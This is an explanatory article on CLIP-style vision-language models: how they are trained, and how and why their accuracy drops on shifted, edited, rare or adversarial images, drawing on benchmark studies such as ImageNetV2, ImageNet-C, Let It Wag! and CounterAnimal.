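# How CLIP and similar vision-language models fail on novel inputs

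## How CLIP matches images with text, and what counts as a novel input

Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training (CLIP) is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, to measure how well a picture fits a description. OpenAI published the method in January 2021 along with several trained models, and the name now also covers open copies that other groups trained the same way. A CLIP model can sort pictures into categories that the user names in words. Image search relies on such models, and many larger AI systems use a CLIP-style network to process pictures.

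CLIP handles many changes in image style that earlier classifiers could not. But it makes mistakes on images that people find easy, such as an animal on an unusual background, an object with a word stuck on it, or a photo with invisible changes to its pixels. How predictable these failures are depends partly on how the model works and partly on what "novel" means for a system trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

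### Two encoders and a shared space

An encoder is a network that turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained eight versions of it. Five used a convolutional network (a ResNet) as the image encoder, and three used a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). A final linear map gives both outputs the same number of dimensions, and the model then scales every embedding to length 1. Images and texts are now in the same space, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are. It is 1 when the embeddings point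 in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training uses pairs of images and texts from the web, in batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. Within a batch, the model computes the similarity of every image with every text. Only $N$ of these $N^2$ combinations are real pairs, and the training loss penalises the model for failing to pick them out:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

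Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is the embedding of its text, and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text, among all the texts in the batch, given image $i$. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the correct image, among all the images in the batch, given text $i$. Training lowers the loss by pulling matching pairs together, which raises the similarity in the numerators, and pushing mismatched pairs apart, which lowers the other similarities in the denominators. A model that assigned equal probability to every option would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4, and a perfect model's loss would approach 0.

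The temperature sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01 because lower values made training unstable.

CLIP's developers first tried to train a model that predicts captions word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a model that predicted only which words occur, in any order. ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs in computer vision, and its usual test has 1,000 categories. Switching to the contrastive loss made training another four times more efficient. In this easier task, the model only has to tell the right text from thousands of random others, so it can lower the loss by using an object's typical background as well as the object. The loss also treats every mismatched pair as unrelated. *Sigmoid Loss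 for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) calls this assumption noisy and imperfect. For example, if two photos of beagles are in the same batch, training pushes each away from the other's caption, even when that caption describes both.

### Classifying without training examples

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching task. The user writes one text per category, and the text encoder embeds each one. The model then embeds the image, computes its similarity to every text, divides each similarity by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities with the same exponential formula as in the loss. It predicts the category with the highest similarity. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that network was trained on.

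Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 to three texts, and the temperature is 0.01. A change to the image then lowers the top similarity to 0.24 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Text | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.28 | 95.0% | 0.24 | 25.9% |
| "a photo of a wolf" | 0.25 | 4.7% | 0.25 | 70.5% |
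| "a photo of a fox" | 0.22 | 0.2% | 0.22 | 3.5% |

At this temperature, each 0.01 difference in similarity multiplies the odds between two texts by $e$, about 2.7, so a lead of 0.03 gives odds of twenty to one. The dog text started 73.7 degrees away from the image and ended 76.1 degrees away, and this change of 2.4 degrees was enough to reverse a confident answer.

The probabilities also depend on the user's list of texts, since they must add up to 100% across the list. In an example from OpenAI's announcement page, *CLIP*, the list contained race labels and a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal". The model put about 32.3% of pictures of people aged 0 to 20 into one of the offensive categories. When OpenAI added the label "child", the share fell to about 8.7%, although the pictures and their embeddings were the same.

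### The relatives and their training data

In the same year, Google trained a similar model, ALIGN, with essentially the same loss on 1.8 billion images and their alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*). OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. SigLIP, from Zhai and colleagues, is trained to judge separately whether each image and text in the batch match, instead of choosing among all the texts. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added caption writing and the reconstruction of masked image features to the training. SigLIP 2 encoders fill the top nine places in the ranking of *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Meta released two more model families in 2025, MetaCLIP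 2 and Perception Encoder. Google's *TIPSv2* (2026) combines the contrastive loss with training on images alone. The newest broad comparison, *Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026), tests a model from the French company Mistral against 13 open models of up to 4 billion parameters. Perception Encoder's largest version, PE-Core-G, leads in image classification. Like CLIP, all these models are trained to bring the embeddings of matching images and texts together.

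The models differ considerably in their training data. OpenAI assembled 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 terms, most of them from Wikipedia, and has never released the collection. SigLIP 2 trained on Google's private WebLI dataset, which has 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. OpenCLIP used the public LAION-400M and LAION-5B collections. LAION-5B holds 5.8 billion items from the Common Crawl web archive, according to the survey *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023). Perception Encoder used 5.4 billion publicly available pairs and 22 million videos (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, *Perception Encoder*, 2025).

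### Why "novel" is hard to pin down

If a classifier was trained only on ImageNet, a researcher can look through the training set and identify what is missing. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for CLIP, because its training set is not public. Even a published dataset is hard to check when it has billions of pictures, because no one can look through them all and a caption search misses anything not described in the captions. For example, one of ALIGN's sample captions is "thumbnail for version as of 21", which does not describe what the picture shows.

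LAION-5B contains image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as matching, so a model trained on it learns some of that CLIP model's criteria for a match. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this to distilling one model into another. Tschannen and colleagues point out that another popular dataset, DFN, relies on a filter network tuned on ImageNet and two well-known caption collections. A good ImageNet score for a DFN model is therefore weaker evidence of how it handles new data than the same score from a model whose training data was not selected with ImageNet in view. Jia and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates of test images from ALIGN's training data, which rules out memorisation of those particular images but leaves in others of the same kind.

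The chosen data are also uneven by design. According to Chuang and colleagues, OpenAI kept every pair for terms with fewer than 20,000 matches and about 20,000 pairs for each more common term. For a term with two million matches, that would be about one pair in a hundred. Before this reduction, the rarer terms account for only 6% of all matches. Reducing the common terms raises that share but adds no rare examples, so a term with 50 matches still has 50. A concept can therefore appear in the training data with very few examples, which makes novelty a matter of degree.

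An image that is familiar to people may be novel to the model, and the reverse. Handwritten digits are among the simplest images, but OpenAI reports that CLIP classified only 88% of those in a classic test set correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI presents this as an example of images that the training data did not cover.

Researchers use the word "novel" for at least five kinds of input. *Natural shift* means unmodified images from a different source or in a different style. ImageNet-R, for example, has art, cartoons and sketches of things that ImageNet shows in photographs. Jia and colleagues rightly describe its images as coming from a drastically different distribution from ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which is full of drawings, so the test is much milder for CLIP than for a classifier that has seen only ImageNet. *Synthetic shift* comes from editing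 an image, such as by blurring it, adding noise or pasting the object onto another background. The experimenter knows exactly what changed, but such changes may seldom occur in real use.

*Rare concepts* are things with few training examples, whatever the style of the picture. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a simple classifier trained on ResNet-50 features of labelled images. CLIP scored more than 20 points higher on car models and dishes of food, but more than 10 points lower on flower species and aircraft variants. They suspect that the amount of relevant training data explains most of the difference. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without access to CLIP's training data.

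A *new combination* arranges familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, such as a sofa on a glacier. More data cannot remove this kind of novelty. OpenAI's 500,000 search terms form some 125 billion pairs, about 300 for every image in the training set, so most pairs would be missing from the training set even if each caption contained several terms. Many of these pairs are nonsense, but plenty make sense.

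Unlike the other kinds, *adversarial inputs* are chosen because the model fails on them. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, found by a computer search, and the result may look ordinary to a person. A typographic attack requires no computation, only a misleading word written on a piece of paper. The five kinds of novel input overlap. For example, a pencil sketch of a rare orchid belongs to at least two.

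### Three senses of "unpredictable"

Claims that CLIP fails unpredictably can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

A model's average accuracy on existing tests does not tell us how accurate it will be on a new kind of data. In the tests of Tomasini and colleagues, PE-Core-G and SigLIP2-g score similarly on ImageNet, at 85.2% and 84.0%, but they score 77.7% and 54.5% on aircraft variants. TIPSv2-g scores 79.8% on ImageNet and only 10.7% on aircraft. Some of these differences may be due to how the tests were run. Bolya and colleagues measured 73.6% on aircraft for the SigLIP 2 model of the same size, so the prompt wording, image resizing or some other setting seems able to change a score by nearly twenty points. This weakens the comparison between PE-Core-G and SigLIP2-g, but it hardly makes the aircraft score easier to predict from the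 ImageNet score.

A harder test from the same group shows that a whole family of models can score well on the usual benchmarks and very badly elsewhere. The group paired each of 191 large photographs with a correct caption and up to three wrong ones that differed in a single small detail, such as the colour of distant statues. People chose correctly 98.6% of the time, while every model scored within ten percentage points of chance (36%). Several text encoders cut the long captions short, sometimes before the detail that differed, but Clipstral and three other models that accept the whole text still scored only 40% to 46%. The test has too few photographs for the differences between the models to mean much.

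However, Radford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 across datasets between CLIP's zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same embeddings with labelled examples, so performance on new data is far from random. But using this relationship to predict zero-shot accuracy requires labelled examples of the new data, which could be used to measure that accuracy directly.

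Unpredictability can also mean that we cannot say beforehand which individual inputs a model will get wrong. If we know that a model classifies 88% of handwritten digits correctly, we can expect about twelve mistakes in a hundred, but we don't know which twelve digits it will misclassify. The 2021 model's ImageNet results suggest why this is difficult to predict. The right label ranked first for 76.2% of the images and in the top five for 95%, so for nearly a fifth of them it ranked second to fifth. At the temperature in the worked example, a difference of a few hundredths in similarity can determine which label ranks first.

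Finally, the model may give wrong answers high probabilities. If errors came with low probabilities, a person could check those answers. This requires calibration, meaning that answers with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. The zero-shot formula does not guarantee calibration. It depends only on the differences between similarities, so an image with similarities of 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12 gets the same 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2% as the dog in the example, even though it fits every text much less well. The user could look at the raw similarities instead, but would need to know how low a similarity must be before the answer is suspect, and that threshold may differ between kinds of images.

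## Comparisons of trained models on standard test sets

Unpredictability in average accuracy is the easiest of these three kinds to study. Researchers run existing models on several sets of labelled images and check how well scores on one set predict scores on another. Most of this work starts from ImageNet, because hundreds of models are available for it and several groups have built alternative test sets with the same categories.

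### Five alternatives to the ImageNet test

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the alternative test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the process that produced the original test set. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, even though the new photographs should have been about as hard as the old ones.

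Chance cannot explain the drop in accuracy, since with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point in either direction. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if a decade of tuning models on the same test images had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels. A small difference in how they selected images, which they had tried hard to avoid, lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

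The other four sets differ from ImageNet more obviously. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects in various scenes. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, drawn from labelled images on Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites.

The table compares four classifiers. ResNet-101 was trained only on ImageNet. The ResNeXt was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last two columns both use OpenAI's best CLIP model of 2021, first zero-shot and then with a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet's training set. The ResNet-101 scores come from Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, and the others from Radford and colleagues.

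| Test set | ResNet-101 | ResNeXt (Instagram) | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, fitted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 86.4% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 78.0% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 57.8% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 59.1% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 68.4% | 77.2% | 75.3% |

Comparing models on the same test set (within a row) is more reliable than comparing one model's scores across test sets (within a column). ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200 categories, and ObjectNet shares 113 with ImageNet. Fewer categories make the task easier, so CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R does not mean that it handles paintings better than photographs.

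ResNet-101 scores 2.7% on ImageNet-A largely because the dataset's makers kept images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that scores on ImageNet-A rise sharply once a model is more accurate than the ResNet-50. Models below that level do little better than guessing, which would give 0.5%. Above it, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Photographs chosen because one model gets them wrong can be much easier for another, and the same caution applies to CounterAnimal, a later set of photographs that CLIP gets wrong.

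### Effective robustness

A model that scores higher on the standard test set usually scores higher on shifted ones too, so a high shifted score is weak evidence of robustness. Taori and colleagues describe one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher shifted score, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

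Their solution is to compare each model with what is normal for its standard accuracy. They fit a baseline $\beta$ to ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from any standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. A model that behaves like the others has $\rho = 0$.

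For ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted can serve as the baseline:

$$\beta(x)=1.11x-20.2$$

with $x$ in per cent. At CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet, it gives $1.11\times 76.2-20.2=64.4$, a drop of 11.8 points. ResNet-101, with the same ImageNet accuracy, scores 64.3%, almost exactly on the line. CLIP scores 70.1%, a drop of 6.1 points, so its effective robustness is 5.7 points. (Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$ before fitting, because a straight line in percentages ignores the ceiling at 100%. In this range the difference is small.)

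Across 78 models trained only on ImageNet, the baseline accounts for practically all the variation in ImageNetV2 scores ($r^2 = 1.00$) and 95% of the variation in ObjectNet scores. Taori and colleagues also tested 86 models whose developers had tried to make them robust, for example by training on distorted images. Most of these techniques gave no benefit under natural shift. Extra training data helped in some cases. An EfficientNet trained with 300 million additional images from a private Google collection had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had −0.23 points.

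Before CLIP, a model's ImageNet accuracy closely predicted its ImageNetV2 accuracy. The same method would have underestimated CLIP's ImageNetV2 accuracy by nearly six points. The error would have been far larger on ImageNet-R, where CLIP scores 51 points higher than ResNet-101.

### CLIP's results in 2021

Radford and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on seven shifted sets, the five above and two made from video frames. The gap was up to 75% smaller for zero-shot CLIP models than for ordinary models of the same ImageNet accuracy. The reduction varied considerably between sets. On ImageNetV2, the gap shrank from about 12 points to 6.

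Part of the improvement comes from CLIP's ability to use different labels, which is useful but different from coping with unfamiliar images. One of the video sets requires the category "person", which an ImageNet classifier lacks, so researchers combine its scores for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person". Writing labels to suit each test set raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly on a few sets, and accounts for 2.3 points of its ObjectNet score.

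Radford and colleagues suspected that ordinary models do badly under distribution shift because they learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet. A zero-shot model cannot learn those patterns, although it can still rely on misleading ones shared by web and test images. To examine this, they fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, which they equate to about three years of progress, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. It fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 points on ObjectNet.

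A model's effective robustness can be high because it does well under shift or because it does rather poorly on ImageNet. The fitted classifier shows why this is a weakness of the measure. It scores 85.4% on ImageNet, and the baseline predicts 74.6% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that accuracy. (This is a slight extrapolation, since the best model used for the baseline scored 83% on ImageNet.) The classifier scores 75.9% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is only 1.3 points, compared with 5.7 for zero-shot CLIP, even though it is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on both test sets. This weakness does not affect CLIP's lead over ResNet-101, because the two have the same ImageNet accuracy. The comparison with the Instagram model is less clear. Zero-shot CLIP is ahead by 14 points on ObjectNet and by only one on sketches, and it is behind by eight on ImageNetV2.

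A classifier fitted to 16 labelled photographs per category matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but is already less robust. Radford and colleagues said they had no confident explanation for this pattern. They noted that CLIP differed from earlier models in its training data and use of language, as well as in being zero-shot. Later experiments investigate the cause directly by retraining CLIP on controlled data.

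CLIP correctly classifies 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST when it matches images to label texts. Logistic regression on raw pixels, one of the simplest machine learning methods, gets 92.5%. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like these digits. However, a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's image embeddings gets 99.2%. The image encoder evidently separates the ten digits very well, so most of the errors must arise in matching the embeddings to the label texts.

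Inputs that seem strange to people may not be difficult for CLIP. On a video test of unusual actions, such as "hammering a phone" and "drilling an egg", it beat the previous best model by ten points. Yet its accuracy was near chance at estimating the distance to the nearest car in a photo, although people judge such distances constantly. Radford and colleagues thought such tasks were unlikely to be in the training data and were confident that many more of them exist.

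Larger CLIP models are not always more accurate. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is larger than its ViT-B/16 and scored higher on ImageNet (75.3% against 68.6%) and on the digits (87.2% against 56.0%), but lower on the distance task (23.1% against 44.0%). Across five CLIP models with ResNet encoders, the average error on 39 tests fell smoothly as computing power grew 44-fold, but results on single tests were much more erratic. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether this came from random differences between training runs or whether larger models really do get worse at some tasks.

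"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, concludes that the model "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". According to the paper, CLIP tries to avoid the problem by training on data so varied that most inputs resemble something in it. The paper calls it naive to assume that this covers every input, since even a dataset as simple as MNIST violates the assumption.

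### Images altered by software

If CLIP's robustness comes from varied training data, it should be less robust to changes that rarely appear on the web. Wang and colleagues tested this with six of OpenAI's CLIP models, though not the largest. The models did well under natural shift, as in the 2021 results, but on edited images they scored below standard models with the same type of image encoder. For example, ImageNet-C applies fifteen kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and artificial snow, at five strengths. A standard ViT-B/16 averaged 60.1% on it, while CLIP's ViT-B/16 averaged 43.9%. On Stylized ImageNet, which changes the style of each photograph, the standard model scored 36.4% and CLIP scored 25.8%.

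Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is significantly less robust to such changes. This conclusion depends on how one measures robustness, because the CLIP models are also less accurate on undamaged images.

| Image encoder | Standard: ImageNet | Standard: ImageNet-C | Points lost | CLIP: ImageNet | CLIP: ImageNet-C | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.2% | 37.0 | 59.9% | 26.7% | 33.2 |
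| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 44.1% | 33.3 | 62.3% | 32.1% | 30.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 50.8% | 27.9 | 63.4% | 40.3% | 23.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 60.1% | 24.1 | 68.4% | 43.9% | 24.6 |

CLIP loses fewer points in three of the four pairs, but a larger share of its original accuracy in all four. Wang and colleagues describe the effective robustness of the two groups as comparable. In these figures, CLIP's large advantage under natural shift disappears on edited images, but they are poor evidence that CLIP is unusually fragile there.

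The results on ImageNet-P are harder to dismiss. This set measures the flip rate, which is how often a model's predicted label changes as an image is altered slightly, for example by a small tilt or a change in brightness. CLIP's flip rate was about twice the standard model's in all four pairs. This would be expected if CLIP's top label often scores only a few hundredths higher in similarity than the next one, although a less accurate model probably has more narrow leads anyway.

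The contrast between natural and edited images also appears in models other than CLIP. Among the models that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. A model's robustness on one kind of image is therefore little help in predicting its robustness on the other.

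### Test images in the training data

CLIP might also do well because it saw some of the test images during training. Radford and colleagues looked for near-duplicates of the test images in the training data and compared CLIP's accuracy on each full test set with its accuracy on the images that had no match. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap with the training data was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. Overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points, and the largest increase was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. In Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photo was taken, 21.5% of the images had matches, but the score rose by only 0.2 points because the duplicates' captions often did not mention the place.

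Wang and colleagues object that this analysis assumes the duplicated images are otherwise like the rest. Radford and colleagues had acknowledged this problem, noting that many of the "duplicates" in one video set were black frames between scenes. Wang and colleagues instead removed all test images that resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr photos that partly overlaps with CLIP's training data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. Wang and colleagues infer that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shift.

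Their method has a serious flaw because it finds duplicates with a CLIP image encoder, an approach that OpenAI had tried and abandoned. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP gives almost perfect similarity scores to pictures of different objects with the same description, such as two soccer balls or two flowers of one species. It also gave surprisingly low scores to copies of the same picture resized by different software, if the picture had a texture such as fur or stripes, so they trained a separate network to recognise altered copies. A filter based on CLIP embeddings probably removes many images that are merely typical of their category. Typical images are likely to be easier, so removing them could lower accuracy even without any memorisation.

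The size of CLIP's advantage is another reason to doubt that duplicated test images explain it. If CLIP scored 64.4% on the ImageNetV2 images that weren't duplicated, like an ordinary model, and got every duplicate right, duplicates would have to make up 16% of the test set to produce its actual score of 70.1%. ObjectNet provides stronger evidence. Its images became available only after OpenAI had collected the training data, so none can have been in it, and CLIP still leads ResNet-101 there by 40 points. Nobody could check how many duplicates OpenAI's detector missed among 400 million images, but exact copies are at most a small part of the explanation. Testing whether *similar* training images matter requires retraining the model without them.

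### How often a concept appears in training

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how accuracy on a category depends on the number of training examples of it. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests, mostly things, such as "tench" or "alley", but also some actions, such as "brushing teeth". They counted how often each concept appears in public training collections. They compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on four of the collections, which range from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. They also studied 24 image generators and found similar trends.

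Udandarao and colleagues counted each concept in three steps. First, they used software to reduce each caption word to its dictionary form and index the captions containing it. A concept of several words counted only if all its words occurred in the same caption. Second, they used a recognition model called RAM++, along with short descriptions written by GPT-4, to identify the concepts in each image. They set a strict threshold, preferring to miss some examples rather than count wrong ones. Third, they kept only the pairs in which both caption and image contained the concept. This last step matters because captions and images often don't match. They shared no listed concept in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, and a manual check of 200 pairs from each dataset gave similar figures.

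They found that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\mathrm{acc}(n)\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

Here $n$ is the number of matching training pairs, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. Since $\log_{10}(n/10)=\log_{10}n-1$, accuracy should be $b$ points lower for a concept that is ten times rarer, whether the count falls from 10,000 to 1,000 or from 100 to 10. The table gives average accuracy by count for four of the models, so the difference between neighbouring columns, excluding the zero column, is an estimate of $b$.

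| Training data and image encoder | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

Across all ten models, accuracy falls by between about 4 and 14 points when a concept is ten times rarer. For the largest LAION model, the average drop is 5.9 points. At that rate, raising accuracy on a concept by about 18 points takes a thousand times as many training examples, so a concept with 50 would need 50,000. The size of the drop varies with frequency, however. This model's accuracy falls 9.0 points from common to fairly common concepts, 5.2 from fairly common to rare, and 3.6 from rare to very rare.

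Common concepts may have more training images that closely resemble the test images, which could explain the trend. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on the 150 million image-text pairs left after earlier researchers had removed the 50 million most similar to test images. Accuracy was much lower overall, but still rose with frequency. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million artificial pairs, in which concepts are distributed differently than on the web. Changing the wording of the labels, or counting concepts only in captions or only in images, did not change the basic result.

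The main analysis leaves out concepts with a count of zero, because a strict counting method can miss concepts that are present. When Udandarao and colleagues included them, the overall trend held. They report that accuracy on these concepts is significantly lower than on the others, which is clearly true of the smaller collections. But the LAION models do about as well on concepts with no recorded examples as on those with one to ten, and the largest gets 60% of the zero-count concepts right. Either the count missed many examples, or the model can recognise some things it has never seen under that name. The data don't show which, so the title's "No 'Zero-Shot'" is too strong a claim for large models.

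Difficulty could also explain low accuracy on rare concepts, because many of the rarest are bird species and aircraft variants, which would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples. The artificial dataset partly addresses this, as does a comparison by Radford and colleagues. They trained the same network on two collections of equal size, one from YFCC100M and one from OpenAI's own data. Average zero-shot accuracy was nearly identical, at 29.6% and 30.0%. But the YFCC model scored 48.6% on flower species, compared with 21.7% for the other, and 3.8% on car models, compared with 10.9%. Both were tested on the same images, so difficulty cannot explain these differences. Radford and colleagues suggest that photographers on Flickr take many pictures of flowers, though they did not count these pictures.

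### Predicting scores on rare concepts

The counts are useful even for models with private training data, because web collections resemble each other. The correlation of concept frequencies between pairs of the four collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. A concept that is rare in LAION-400M is therefore likely to be rare in OpenAI's data too.

Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag!, with 130,000 images of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP-style models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 75.5% on ImageNet to 45.3% on Let It Wag!. The best model, a ViT-H/14 trained on the filtered DFN data, fell from 83.4% to 71.9%.

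ImageNet accuracy is a much looser guide to these scores than it was to ImageNetV2 scores for ordinary models. Three models illustrate this:

| Training data and image encoder | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-DFN, ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaCLIP-400M, ViT-L/14 | 76.2% | 52.8% |
| CommonPool, ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 47.0% |

The three models score almost the same on ImageNet but differ by nearly ten points on rare concepts, where the smallest model scores best. Training data seems to matter more here than model size. The aircraft scores of PE-Core-G and SigLIP2-g suggest a similar spread among 2025 encoders.

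### Correlation and cause

Comparing trained models can show that a relationship holds across many of them, which is often enough to make predictions. It provides much weaker evidence of why the relationship holds, because models can differ in several ways. CLIP, for example, differs from ResNet-101 in its training images, use of captions, loss, size and architecture.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) counts a classifier as robust if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of its accuracy under distribution shift. Only three models met this standard for natural shift: CLIP's ViT-L/14, ALIGN and a similar model called BASIC. All three learned by contrasting images with text, used at least 400 million training examples, had large image encoders and trained long enough to become accurate. The paper recommends treating all four properties as prerequisites,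 but comparing three models that share them all cannot show which are necessary. The definition also already requires the last property, because a model with low ImageNet accuracy cannot qualify.

A line fitted to existing models can also fail without warning on a new kind of model. The ImageNetV2 baseline worked for 78 models because they had all been trained on the same photographs, but no one could have predicted from it that a model trained on web captions would score well above the line. The frequency trend may generalize better, since it held across several collections and architectures, but it describes averages over many concepts, and individual concepts can differ greatly from it.

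None of these methods identifies the individual images that a model will get wrong. In a small comparison of CLIP with people, Radford and colleagues asked five people to sort 3,669 photographs into 37 breeds of cat and dog. Without examples to learn from, the people averaged 54% accuracy and CLIP got 93.5%. The breeds that were hardest for CLIP also tended to be hardest for the people. Human difficulty therefore helped predict CLIP's errors on pets, which seem to be common in its training data, but it doesn't help on MNIST, where people make almost no mistakes.

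## Photographs selected because CLIP gets them wrong

The standard test sets in these comparisons, such as ImageNet-A, are all based on ImageNet, so they are good at exposing misleading cues that a model learns from ImageNet. But CLIP learns from captioned web pictures, in which different cues may accompany a name. If most web pictures of ice bears (ImageNet's name for polar bears) show snow, a CLIP model may treat snow as evidence for the words "ice bear". A test set can reveal this only if it includes ice bears without snow.

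*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set built around CLIP's own errors. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested CLIP on edited images.) A spurious feature is a cue that goes with a label in the training data but isn't part of the object. CounterAnimal focuses on one kind, the background.

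### Building CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet's categories and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. They checked the photographs by hand and removed any that were damaged, showed the wrong animal or more than one kind, or had an animal that was largely hidden or too small in the picture. They then gave the rest one of 14 background labels, such as "snow", "grass", "road" or "human", and dropped any that were too hard to label.

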